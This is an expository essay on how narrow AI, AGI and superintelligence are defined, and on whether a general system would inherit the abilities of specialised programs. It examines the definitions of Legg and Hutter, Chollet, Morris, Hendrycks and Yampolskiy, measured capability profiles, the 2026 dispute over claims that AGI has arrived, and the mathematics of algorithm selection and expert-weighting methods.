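# Narrow AI and Artificial General Intelligence: Does a General System Include the Abilities of Specialised Ones?

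## What narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence mean

Writers on artificial intelligence sort real and imagined systems into three grades: artificial narrow intelligence (ANI), artificial general intelligence (AGI) and artificial superintelligence (ASI). A narrow system is competent at one task or a limited family of tasks. A general system performs at about the level of a median human, or better, on most cognitive tasks. A superintelligence is a general system far above human level on virtually all cognitive tasks. Writers often argue that an AGI would have the abilities of existing narrow programs, so it would be superhuman at many things as soon as it existed, and that one could therefore discuss AGI and ASI together.

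The standard example of narrow AI is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 and could do nothing but play chess. A later example is AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) rates as superhuman at Go and not competent at anything else. Narrowness comes in degrees. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, reached superhuman level at Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), so *AI as IA* (2025) ranks it as less narrow than Deep Blue. A short entry on narrow AI on the online forum LessWrong describes large language models as less narrow still, because text is such a large domain.

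People disagree over whether any present system qualifies as AGI, so an imagined example is safer. One would be a program put to work in an accounts department that could learn the firm's software from the manual, draft a letter to a late-paying customer and pick up a card game by watching the staff play, all about as well as an ordinary adult. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2007) gave a similar test in a talk, saying that an AGI should be able to learn a game by example and figure out the rules on its own, whereas Deep Blue just plays chess.

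*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) defines ASI by comparison with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably outperform that group on virtually any problem, in perhaps a tenth of the time. The paper excludes AlphaGo and AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structure, because they lack this breadth. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in *AI as IA*, also requires breadth, defining a superintelligence as something that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Bostrom also allows for "domain-specific" superintelligences, and *AI as IA* classes Deep Blue and AlphaZero as examples. Under the definition in *From AGI to ASI*, they are narrow systems with superhuman skill.

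### Where the terms come from

The founders of the field wanted general intelligence from the start. In the late 1950s Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, with the programmer J. C. Shaw, wrote the General Problem Solver. The program broke a goal into smaller and smaller subgoals until a simple rule of thumb could handle each one. It could solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, and sums in which letters stand for digits, such as DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT. Pennachin and Goertzel, in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, do not count these as general problems, because the program did not learn, and they attribute its limits to its rigid procedure. By the time they wrote, most of the field had long since turned to specialised areas such as chess, medical diagnosis and theorem-proving, with some great successes.

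In 1980 the philosopher John Searle distinguished "weak" AI, which treats the computer as a tool for studying the mind, from "strong" AI, the thesis that a computer running the right program would itself have a mind. The distinction does not depend on how many tasks a system can do. A chess program that understood chess would be a case of strong AI in Searle's sense, but a system that did every office job without understanding any of them would not. Later usage is inconsistent. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) lists "weak AI" as another name for narrow AI, which departs from Searle's meaning, while *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* (2025) keeps to it by treating AGI and strong AI as fundamentally different.

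"Narrow", by contrast, refers to breadth. In his 2007 talk, Goertzel said he believed he had taken the term "narrow AI" from a book by the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. Goertzel applied it to Deep Blue and to the Stanford car that won the DARPA Grand Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles.

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper for the Fifth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology. The paper was mainly about the risk of an arms race between automated military powers. By advanced AGI, Gubrud meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that could replace a human mind in practically any industrial or military operation. These systems did not have to be conscious, which separates his term from Searle's.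 Because they could "rival or surpass" the brain, this early use of the term covered both human-level and superhuman systems.

Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin made "artificial general intelligence" the title of a collection of research papers, after discussions with contributors including Pei Wang, Peter Voss and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. Goertzel (2023), in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, recalls that Gubrud's earlier use came to light only afterwards, and that the book and a conference series running since 2006 gradually made the term familiar to researchers. He dates the book to 2005, but the publisher's record for Goertzel and Pennachin's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007) lists a hardcover published in November 2006 and a copyright date of 2007.

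Pennachin and Goertzel were both sceptical about what narrow AI contributes to general AI. In the book's opening chapter they argue that the best way to build one aspect of mind in isolation is often very different from the best way to build it inside an integrated system, and Goertzel told his 2007 audience that decades of narrow programs had brought general AI little closer. They doubted that combining programs such as chess players and route planners would produce an AGI. The argument that an AGI would include narrow abilities is about what work an AGI could take over once somebody had built one, by whatever means, so one can accept it along with everything Pennachin and Goertzel wrote about how to build AGI.

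The classification into ANI, AGI and ASI took longer to settle, and was common in academic writing by the early 2020s. Goertzel's talk had three categories, but the highest was a "totally general" intelligence, a mathematical ideal that would need more computing power than the physical universe contains. In 2020 the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy still abbreviated narrow AI as NAI and superintelligence as SAI. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) briefly defines ANI as having a narrow range of abilities, AGI as having abilities on a par with a human's, and ASI as "more capable than a human", without defending the classification. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) explain the same scheme to readers of economics in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*.

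The 2022 wording makes plain that the first step of the ladder, from ANI to AGI, adds breadth, while the second, from AGI to ASI, raises the level of ability. A narrow system may already be far above human level at its one task, and O'Neill and colleagues allow for this by defining ANI as performing a single function "at human level or better". Treating the ladder as a single scale of power would therefore rank Deep Blue below an AGI that loses to it at chess.

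### The argument in five steps

Spelled out, the argument that an AGI would begin with superhuman abilities goes as follows.

1. An AGI has the general range of human cognitive abilities.
2. Programs already perform some specific human abilities, often better than people do.
3. A general system could call those programs, copy them, or learn to do what they do.
4. So it would have those abilities at the programs' level.
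5. So it would be superhuman in part from the start, and one can analyse ASI alongside it.

The verbs "call", "copy" and "learn" in step 3 describe different arrangements. A system that calls a chess engine sends it the position and plays the move it returns. A system that copies the engine contains the engine's program and needs another part to decide when to use it. A system that learns chess practises until its own general machinery plays well, with no engine in its design.

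Gubrud made most of this argument in 1997. He imagined a computer that could think a problem through with direct access to "number-crunching processors, hard-fact databases" and automated test benches, and he concluded that "merely to reproduce human intelligence is thus probably to surpass human capability." This advantage comes from calling other machines. The computer also has advantages that don't depend on specialised programs, since it does not tire and its makers can copy it without educating each copy for twenty years.

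Yampolskiy (2020) gives the boldest version in *Human ≠ AGI*, where he calls an agent general if it can learn anything that another agent can learn. A true AGI is then a superset of all possible narrow AIs, and he concludes that it equals superintelligence in capability. Step 5 then hardly needs steps 2 to 4, because this definition of AGI already includes the narrow abilities. Humans are not general intelligences in this sense. The machines of 2020 could translate between hundreds of languages, win most games and write poetry. He also argues, more modestly, that a single agent with all such abilities would on average outperform any individual person across all problem domains, though perhaps not humanity as a whole.

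Goertzel expects something similar, but his argument relies less on definitions. Computers already far exceed people at multiplying large numbers and solving algebra equations, so by the time someone builds a system that can match people in every domain, he thinks it will very likely be "vastly superhuman" in a variety of ways. He finds "human-level AGI" a confusing name for such a system and proposes "Human-Capable AGI", meaning a system at least as intelligent as people in each major respect and possibly far beyond them in some.

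Genewein and colleagues make the same prediction about the first AGI, for a slightly different reason. They write that current AI models are already superhuman in many respects and lack only sufficient generality. If the general system grows out of such models, it need not acquire the superhuman skills from outside. Yet they distinguish firmly between AGI and ASI, and most of their report is about how the first might lead to the second. It is therefore possible to accept one half of step 5 without the other. Yampolskiy accepts both, while Genewein and colleagues hold that the first AGI would be superhuman in part but still treat ASI as a further stage.

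### Covering a task and matching the specialist

Whether a general system has a specialised system's abilities depends largely on what "have" means. A system covers a task if it can do it at a stated human standard, and it matches the specialist if it does the task as well as the best specialised system. In chess, the median human player knows the rules, notices simple threats and can get to the end of a game, but plays far worse than the best chess engine. An AGI that played exactly as well as this person would meet the median-human standard for chess, but Deep Blue, a machine of the 1990s, would beat it every time.

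Whether a general system includes a specialised system's abilities depends on the standard of performance required, which can be raised. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* summarises a framework that grades a system at a task by the share of people it outperforms: more than half for "competent", 90 per cent for "expert", 99 per cent for "virtuoso" and everyone for "superhuman". Even a superhuman system may not match the best specialised one. A chess program, for example, could beat every human grandmaster and still lose consistently to a stronger engine.

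Yampolskiy imagines a company that announces a human-level AI and invites a visitor to try it. The visitor asks it to multiply 317 by 913 and to memorise a phone number, and it fails at both. The company explains that most people would fail too, and that it promised human-level AI. A person can do the multiplication with pencil and paper, so human abilities include the task, but a pocket calculator does it at once. Pennachin and Goertzel remark that people cannot even imitate a pocket calculator without unreasonable delays. If Yampolskiy's imaginary system had a calculator and could tell when to use it, it would multiply as well as the calculator does, even though its own arithmetic would be no better.

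Step 1 of the argument, that an AGI has the general range of human abilities, needs only the covering reading, on which the system can play chess, multiply and translate at some human standard. This leaves open whether it can match chess engines and calculators. Step 2 is that programs often do better than people at specific tasks. It doesn't yet imply anything about how those programs compare with the general system.

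Step 4, that the system would have the abilities at the programs' level, requires the system to match each program in question. Step 1 cannot establish this, so step 3 must justify the move from covering the programs' tasks to matching their performance. The choice of verb in step 3 therefore matters. If the system calls or copies a chess engine, it gains the engine's own play, and the matching reading is the natural one. If it learns chess for itself, it may end up anywhere between the median player and the engine, and "learn to do what they do" may mean only covering the same task.

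Step 5 has to be read in two further ways. A system is superhuman in part if it surpasses the best people at some tasks, even if it falls short of every leading specialised program. An ASI would have to be far better than people at virtually all cognitive tasks, including those at which no program yet beats people.

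## What each definition of general intelligence implies about narrow abilities

Step 1 of the argument, that an AGI has the general range of human cognitive abilities, means something different under each definition of AGI. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) finds no agreed definition and argues that none can be neutral, because whoever writes one has to decide which tasks matter and which people set the standard. For example, a definition that includes making coffee in a stranger's kitchen as a test requires a robot, while one that covers only mental tasks does not. The five definitions below also differ in how one would measure a system against them, which affects whether an AGI could meet the definition and still lack an ability that some narrow program has.

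### A weighted sum over all environments

In 2007 Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned the description into a single number:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ,π)

Here π is the agent, or more exactly the rule it uses to pick each action from what it has seen so far. An environment, μ, is a program that receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, such as a series of chess games against a fixed opponent with a reward for each win. V(μ,π) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit, so simple environments count for far more than complicated ones. Σ adds up the weighted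 rewards over every such environment that a computer could in principle run, and the total, Υ (a capital upsilon), is the agent's intelligence.

Suppose the shortest program for the chess environment is 1,000 bits long. Losing every game then lowers an agent's Υ by at most 2^(−1000), a decimal that begins with about 300 zeros. An agent could therefore have a very high Υ and be hopeless at chess, or at any other particular task of some complexity, if it did well in enough simple environments. The loss does depend on the programming language used to measure K, and one could choose a language in which the chess program is short and chess has substantial weight. The formula alone therefore does not determine how much chess matters.

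Legg and Hutter don't specify the value of Υ at which an agent becomes an AGI, and nobody can calculate the score exactly because no general procedure computes K. The formula is more useful for defining a theoretical maximum, the ideal agent AIXI. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, place "Universal AI" at the far end of the continuum of machine intelligence, well beyond human-level AGI.

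Yampolskiy concludes from Legg's definition that modern AI is already smarter than any human if performance is averaged across all possible problems, a result he calls somewhat controversial. However, Legg's formula gives most of its weight to very simple environments rather than weighting all problems equally, so one cannot tell from a list of impressive skills, such as translation and game-playing, which of two agents has the higher score.

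### How efficiently a system learns

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, the AI researcher who devised the ARC-AGI tests, objects to measuring intelligence by skill because developers can give a program almost any amount of skill at one task by supplying enough training data or hand-written knowledge. He proposes measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks, taking into account what it knew at the start and how much experience it needed.

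In passages that Yampolskiy quotes, Chollet distinguishes degrees of generalisation. A robust system can handle unfamiliar cases of a known task, while a flexible system can handle situations its makers did not foresee across a broad category of related tasks. He reserves "generality" for a system that can adapt across the whole range of tasks within human experience. He mentions a further degree, "universality", only as a theoretical addition. It would extend to any task that anyone could practically tackle in our universe.

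Deep Blue does badly on this measure because its engineers supplied its skill and it could not acquire another. A system that had never encountered chess could do very well if it learned unfamiliar tasks quickly. It would be able to learn chess, but it could not play yet.

Fast learning also doesn't guarantee a high level of skill. Imagine one system that reaches the standard of a club player after fifty games and then stops improving, and another that needs ten million games but ends up beating grandmasters. The first learns much more efficiently up to club standard, but the second becomes the better chess player. So although an AGI in Chollet's sense should, with practice, learn to do the tasks that people can do, the definition doesn't imply that it would match a specialised system at any of them.

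The ARC-AGI tests put the idea into practice. The early versions are puzzles on coloured grids, in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples. ARC-AGI-3 puts an agent into unfamiliar interactive environments with no instructions in words, so it must discover both the goal and how to reach it. The testers count the agent's actions and compare them with a human baseline. This comparison comes fairly close to measuring efficiency, though only in small artificial worlds.

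### A median standard on most tasks

Chollet's definition leaves the required level of skill open, but Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues specify it in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), the source of the performance grades described earlier. They arrange these grades in a grid with two columns: "narrow", for a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and "general", for a wide range of non-physical tasks that includes learning new skills. The examples in the general column reflect their judgement in September 2023.

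| Level of performance | Standard | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| Exceptional (originally "virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
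| Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, the chess engine Stockfish | None (this would be ASI) |

Morris and colleagues think "Competent AGI" fits most earlier ideas of AGI best. Such a system performs at or above the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks. "Skilled" raises the standard somewhat, because they compare the system only with people who have the relevant skill. They would judge its written English against literate, fluent adults, and presumably its chess against people who play chess. Even so, a system exactly at the median would lose to about half of all chess players, while Stockfish beats all of them. The 50th percentile is a minimum, so a Competent AGI might play as well as Stockfish, but the definition doesn't require it.

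The word "most" permits larger gaps, so an AGI under this definition need not be able to do every task that narrow systems perform. Morris and colleagues do not specify what share of the tasks a system must pass. They expect it to be very high but "probably not" 100 per cent, since individual people are not good at everything. If a benchmark had 1,000 tasks and a pass mark of 95 per cent, an AGI could fail 50 of them completely, possibly including chess.

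According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the split into two columns makes generality all or nothing, and they propose five levels of generality based on how broad a set of tasks a system has mastered. These levels would help classify a system that could do half of what people can do, which has no obvious place in the grid. They would not change the point about chess, because the range of tasks a system can do does not measure how well it does each one.

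### Ten domains and an average

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as AI that is at least the equal of a well-educated adult, both in the range of its mental abilities and in how good it is at them. They take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model that psychologists built up over many decades by analysing which test results tend to go together. From it they derive ten domains and give each a weight of ten points, so that a system which passes everything scores 100 per cent. They scored two models from OpenAI:

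| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

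The tests are tasks one might give a person, such as recalling the gist of a story, multiplying three small numbers quickly, or deciding which of two notes is higher. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are measuring what well-educated individuals can often do, not a superhuman combination of everything that all such people know. Chess is not one of the domains, so a system could score 100 per cent with only as much chess ability as the reasoning and planning tests require, though a system with full marks in reasoning and memory could probably learn the game.

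The cap of ten points per domain also prevents the scale from measuring ability above the human standard. GPT-5 already scores ten in mathematics, and a system that proved important new theorems would score the same. One AGI with a perfect score might therefore rival the best specialised programs while another performed only like a capable graduate.

A total score below 100 per cent can conceal a complete failure in one ability. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a system that scores 90 per cent overall but zero on long-term memory storage. It would have a kind of amnesia and have to relearn the context in every interaction. Their definition requires 100 per cent for AGI, so the system would not qualify, but a reader who saw only the 90 might well think it was close. They therefore recommend reporting all ten scores, which make up the system's capability profile.

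Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tries to repair the total instead. An ordinary average lets strength in one domain make up for weakness in another, so he replaces it with a generalised mean:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

The s values are the scores in the n domains. With p = 1, M(p) is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores reduce the result more. M(0) is defined as the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the scores, and at p = −1 the formula gives the harmonic mean. Fourati averages M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-4's score from 27 per cent to 7, and GPT-5's from 58 (the total he took from Hendrycks and colleagues, who now give 57) to 24.

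The size of GPT-5's drop depends partly on how Fourati handles zeros. A single zero, such as GPT-5's for memory storage, would reduce the geometric and harmonic means to zero, so he replaces it with a tiny positive number. A different number would change the result somewhat. He finds some confirmation in ARC-AGI-2, where versions of GPT-5 scored about 10 and 18 per cent, closer to his score of 24 than to the ordinary average of 58, but agreement with one benchmark is weak evidence. His basic criticism of averages doesn't depend on that benchmark. If nine domains score 100 and one scores zero, the ordinary average is still 90, while the geometric mean is zero.

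In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores of 27 and 57 per cent, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), from November, still took its scores from their table. The 57 per cent score measures a 2025 model, so it does not show how a system released in late 2026 would score.

### Whether borrowed abilities count

Hendrycks and colleagues also discuss tool use, which matters for step 3 of the argument, where a general system may call an outside program. Many language models search a database or the web before they answer, which reduces their factual errors. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", meaning that a system uses one strength to work around a weakness. In their view, the search hides the model's unreliable recall and its lack of any memory of its own experience. If one treated chess the same way,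 an AGI that consulted Stockfish would be working around its own weakness at chess.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, including Legg and Morris, 2026) takes nearly the opposite view. It proposes testing the whole system, including any built-in tools, because developers often do not disclose how a system works inside and its parts may be hard to separate. The paper acknowledges that this awkwardly seems to imply that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. Under this approach, an AGI with Stockfish built in counts as playing chess at Stockfish's level.

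They add that any judgement of whether such a system would be superhuman should compare it with people working under the same conditions, including the same access to external tools. A person who can consult Stockfish also plays at Stockfish's level, so if the AGI's superiority at chess comes entirely from the engine, it disappears when the human opponent can use the engine too.

### A superset of every narrow system

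Of the five definitions, only Yampolskiy's implies that an AGI includes the abilities of all narrow systems. Under this definition, a general agent can learn anything that another agent can, so an AGI can learn to do whatever any existing or possible narrow system has learned to do.

The reasoning is valid, but its conclusion is true only because of how Yampolskiy defines AGI. Suppose we defined a "complete athlete" as a person able to learn any sport to the standard of anyone else. It would follow that a complete athlete could learn to run as fast as any sprinter and lift as much as any weightlifter, but we would have learned nothing about sport or about whether such a person could exist. Similarly, Yampolskiy's definition specifies what a system would have to be like to count as AGI, but it gives no reason to expect that the systems engineers are building will meet that definition.

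A system that *can* learn whatever Stockfish does may not have learned it yet, and it may never play as well unless "learn" means "learn to the same standard". Yampolskiy seems to intend the stronger meaning, since he describes an AGI's domain of performance as "any efficiently learnable capability". His superset then consists of abilities the system could acquire, and we would still need to know how long acquiring them would take.

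Yampolskiy's main claim, that human beings are not general intelligences, relies on the same definition. He sorts tasks into those that come naturally to people, such as walking and understanding speech, those that take talent and effort, such as playing Go or the violin, and those that no human could learn. Humans fail the definition if another agent could learn even one task of the last kind.

Yampolskiy takes one possible example of a limit on human abilities from the AI researcher Yann LeCun. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. Suppose a surgeon cut them in infancy and inserted a device that always scrambled their order in the same way. All the information would still arrive, but LeCun thinks the visual cortex would never learn to see as well as it normally does, because its wiring relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the image. Another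 example, from Chollet, is that people are fairly good at finding a short route through a set of points, but they are worse at finding the *longest* route than a very simple rule: always go next to the farthest point. Yampolskiy adds abilities that narrow AI already had in 2020, including recovering passwords from the sound of typing and telling from a photograph of the retina whether someone smokes.

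Some of these examples are stronger than others. The longest-route problem shows that people are bad at a task, but not that they could not learn it. Yampolskiy suggests a stricter test, which is to estimate how long a person would need to learn a task and count it as impossible if that is more than 120 years, a generous human lifetime. He does not carry out the estimate. Still, his claim holds if there is even one task that people cannot learn unaided, and it would be surprising if there were none.

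If humans are not general in this sense, then a machine that equals humans need not be general either. Yampolskiy keeps the two apart by calling the machine "human-level artificial intelligence", and his equation of AGI with superintelligence applies only to the universal learner. A reader who borrows his result without this distinction can easily reason as follows:

1. An AGI can do whatever any narrow AI can do.
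2. This company has built an AGI.
3. So the company's system can do whatever any narrow AI can do.

The first premise is true if "AGI" means Yampolskiy's universal learner. The second, if it is ever true, will probably be true of AGI as Morris or Hendrycks defines it, a system that does about as well as a skilled or well-educated adult. No single meaning of "AGI" makes both premises plausible, so the conclusion does not follow.

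### Measured profiles of present systems

Most definitions don't settle which particular abilities a system has, so these have to be measured one by one. Burnell and colleagues propose testing ten faculties, from perception and memory to social cognition, each with several tasks that the system's developers have not seen. The result for each faculty would be the percentage of people the system outperforms in a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. They illustrate the method only with invented systems, and they report large gaps in the available tests for attention, learning, metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking) and social cognition.

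The ability profiles of real systems have so far been strikingly uneven, or what researchers now call "jagged". *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure this unevenness. For each task, the method subtracts the average human score from the model's score and divides by the human standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. This gives the number of standard deviations by which the model is above or below the average person. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these results across all tasks. A model that was above the human average by the same number of standard deviations on every task would have an index of zero, as would a model that was uniformly below it.

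Morris and colleagues compare two of Google's models on a mathematics competition, AIME 2025, and on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average in mathematics and 1.02 below it on the puzzles, which gives an index of 1.50. The newer Gemini 3 Pro was above average on both, by 2.29 and 0.47, and its index fell to 0.91 because its performance was more even. As Morris and colleagues point out, a comparison on only two tasks is just an illustration. The two human averages are also not quite comparable, because the competition's baseline consists of relatively expert people.

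They also cap each result, at three standard deviations in the example, so that one vastly superhuman ability doesn't outweigh the rest. The cap is sensible for measuring unevenness, but it removes information needed to compare a general system with specialised ones. A program slightly better than almost every human chess player and an engine that no human can beat would both score three.

*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) provides a broader set of measurements, estimating eight kinds of ability for several AI systems. Memory for facts, language and social cognition were among the strongest, and planning of actions, instrumental reasoning and object permanence (understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight) were among the weakest. The order was largely the same across systems, although the overall level differed, which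 suggests a common cause. One possible cause, proposed in *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026), is that some brain functions shape what people do but are hard to infer from their behaviour alone, so a model trained on records of behaviour has little chance of learning them. This is a hypothesis, and the paper calls for new kinds of data to act on it.

### The dispute over whether AGI has arrived

In September 2026 OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. The company's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of the beginning of "the AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company NVIDIA, said that "AGI has arrived." On 10 September the AGI Society, an association of researchers in the field, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which points out that neither man specified a definition, a test or a threshold. It is therefore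 unclear which of the abilities discussed above they were attributing to the model.

The Society compared Astra's published results with the tests that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation. No test is generally accepted, and Astra has not been tried on some of them. For the imitation game, the Society relied on evidence from earlier GPT models. Astra scored 62.7 or 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the software around it, and ARC Prize, which runs the test, cautions that even a perfect result would not prove AGI. OpenAI reports 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of a computer, and 57.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work through typed commands. These figures are impressive,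 but they do not amount to a capability profile because the tests differ in difficulty. Without human scores for each test, it is impossible to say whether 57.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench is a weaker performance than 72.6 per cent on OSWorld.

Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. According to OpenAI, a more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra then helped to formalise and check it. The Society comments that what several systems can do between them is not necessarily what Astra can do. Similarly, a single future AGI system would not necessarily be able to do everything that existing programs have achieved between them.

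Some researchers deny that present systems are general at all. Rainer Rehak's *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2025) puts every existing AI system, including language models, "undoubtedly" in the narrow category. He bases this more on his idea of AGI than on the range of tasks that models perform. He describes AGI as a system with autonomous learning, abstract thought, creativity, motivation, consciousness and emotions, so a program could do every office job and still be narrow. His examples, which include Google's Bard and Meta's early LLaMA, are also dated. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reaches a negative verdict for a different reason. It argues that a model equals a well-educated adult only if it matches one across the full range of abilities, and that the systems researchers tested in 2025 did not.

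Others set the standard by how a system learns or what it creates. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, told the science journalist George Musser that a truly intelligent system would be compact and would not have to read the whole internet first. His objection is similar to Chollet's definition. Goertzel, who had been using Astra, said that it was faster than he was but did nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark.

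Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, holds by contrast that AGI arrived years ago. He told Musser that generality and level of intelligence are separate dimensions, so a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. He considers those models general because predicting text well requires so much knowledge of the world that people can ask them to do almost anything. *Levels of AGI*, by Morris and colleagues, would place this conception of AGI at the "emerging" level of its grid.

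If Agüera y Arcas is right, we can already test step 5 of the argument against the language models of 2023. They were general in his sense, but Morris and colleagues judged them no better than "emerging" at most tasks, including mathematics. Calculators had long done arithmetic perfectly, but being general did not by itself give the models that ability.

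## The mathematics of one system that contains many specialised methods

A single system that contains a language model, a calculator, a chess engine and any number of other programs needs a selector to send each task to the right component. Computer scientists have proved several results about how well such systems can perform, but the strongest guarantees require conditions that are hard to meet or more computing time than is available.

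### Choosing a method for each task

A selector is a rule that assigns an algorithm to every problem in a collection. Rice began the general study of selectors in *The Algorithm Selection Problem* (1975). *ASlib* (2015), which presents a library of test problems for selectors, gives a modern version of the task. Given a collection of problems, a set of algorithms, and a measure of how well each algorithm does on each problem, the aim is to find the selector with the best average performance.

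A perfect selector picks the best available algorithm for each problem, so the combined system does as well on every problem as the best algorithm it contains. If it contained Stockfish, it would match Stockfish at chess, and the same is true of every other program inside it. Step 4 of the argument depends on this result.

Researchers call this ideal the "virtual best solver" and compare it with the "single best solver", the algorithm that does best overall when used on every problem. *The Algorithm Selection Competitions 2015 and 2017* (2018) reports that on the 2017 problems where speed counted, the ideal was on average 31.8 times faster than the single best solver. The selectors entered in the competitions brought significant improvements but fell short of the ideal, and none did well on every type of problem. According to *Automated Algorithm Selection* (2018), large gains can be expected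 when the algorithms have different strengths and some feature of a problem that is quick to compute indicates which one to use. It is much harder to tell which of two similar programs will solve a given timetabling puzzle sooner than to tell a chess position from a letter in French.

An invented example shows what a selector's mistakes cost. A system contains a legal program and a medical program, each of which correctly answers 95 per cent of the questions in its own field and 20 per cent of those in the other. If the selector sends a proportion p of the questions to the right program, the system's score is

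95p + 20(1 − p).

If the selector is right 90 per cent of the time, this comes to 85.5 + 2, or 87.5 per cent. The system covers both fields but is less accurate than each specialist in its own field, and it would reach 95 per cent only if the selector never made a mistake.

A single general program that scores 80 per cent in both fields equals the combination when 95p + 20(1 − p) = 80, which gives p = 0.8. The selector therefore has to be right more than 80 per cent of the time for the combination to score higher. If the general program improves to 90 per cent, the selector has to be right more than 93 per cent of the time.

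The system can also include the general program as a fallback. Suppose the selector gives a high confidence rating to 80 per cent of the questions and sends 98 per cent of those to the right program, but only 58 per cent of the rest. Its overall accuracy is still 90 per cent. If the system gives the low-confidence questions to the general program, its score rises from 87.5 to 90.8 per cent, although the selector is no better than before. This requires confidence ratings that identify the questions the selector is more likely to send to the wrong program.

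Selecting a method also takes time, and *ASlib* notes that performance measurements should include the time spent computing a problem's features. *Algorithm Selection for Combinatorial Search Problems* (2012) cites a proof by Guo that algorithm selection is undecidable in general, which means that no single procedure can solve every case. People can still build a good selector for a particular family of problems.

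### Learning which method to trust

A selector may have no useful features to go on, in which case it has to learn from experience which methods are reliable. The standard model has N "experts", which can be programs of any kind, and T rounds. In each round the system picks an expert, and then every expert incurs a loss between 0 (perfect) and 1 (as bad as possible). The system's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the single expert that did best over all the rounds.

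A system that always follows the expert with the best record so far can lose much more than any of its experts. Suppose there are two experts, and one starts slightly ahead. In every round from then on, whichever is ahead loses 1 and the other loses 0, so they keep changing places. After 10,000 rounds, each expert has lost about 5,000, and the system that followed the leader has lost about 10,000.

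Freund and Schapire (1996) introduced a better method, now called Hedge, in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*.

1. Give every expert the same weight.
2. In each round, choose an expert at random, with probabilities in proportion to the weights.
3. When the losses are known, multiply each expert's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is a fixed positive number, and repeat from step 2.

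An expert that keeps doing badly soon has almost no weight, but the system never commits itself entirely to the current leader. *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) gives Freund and Schapire's guarantee: if η = √((8/T) ln N), the expected regret is at most

√((T/2) ln N),

where ln is the natural logarithm. With 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.074, so a loss of 1 reduces an expert's weight by about 7 per cent. The regret is at most about 186, or 0.019 a round. Adding experts costs little, because the bound depends on the logarithm of their number. A million experts would raise it only to 263. Short trials are relatively expensive, since with 1,000 experts and only 100 rounds the bound is 0.19 a round.

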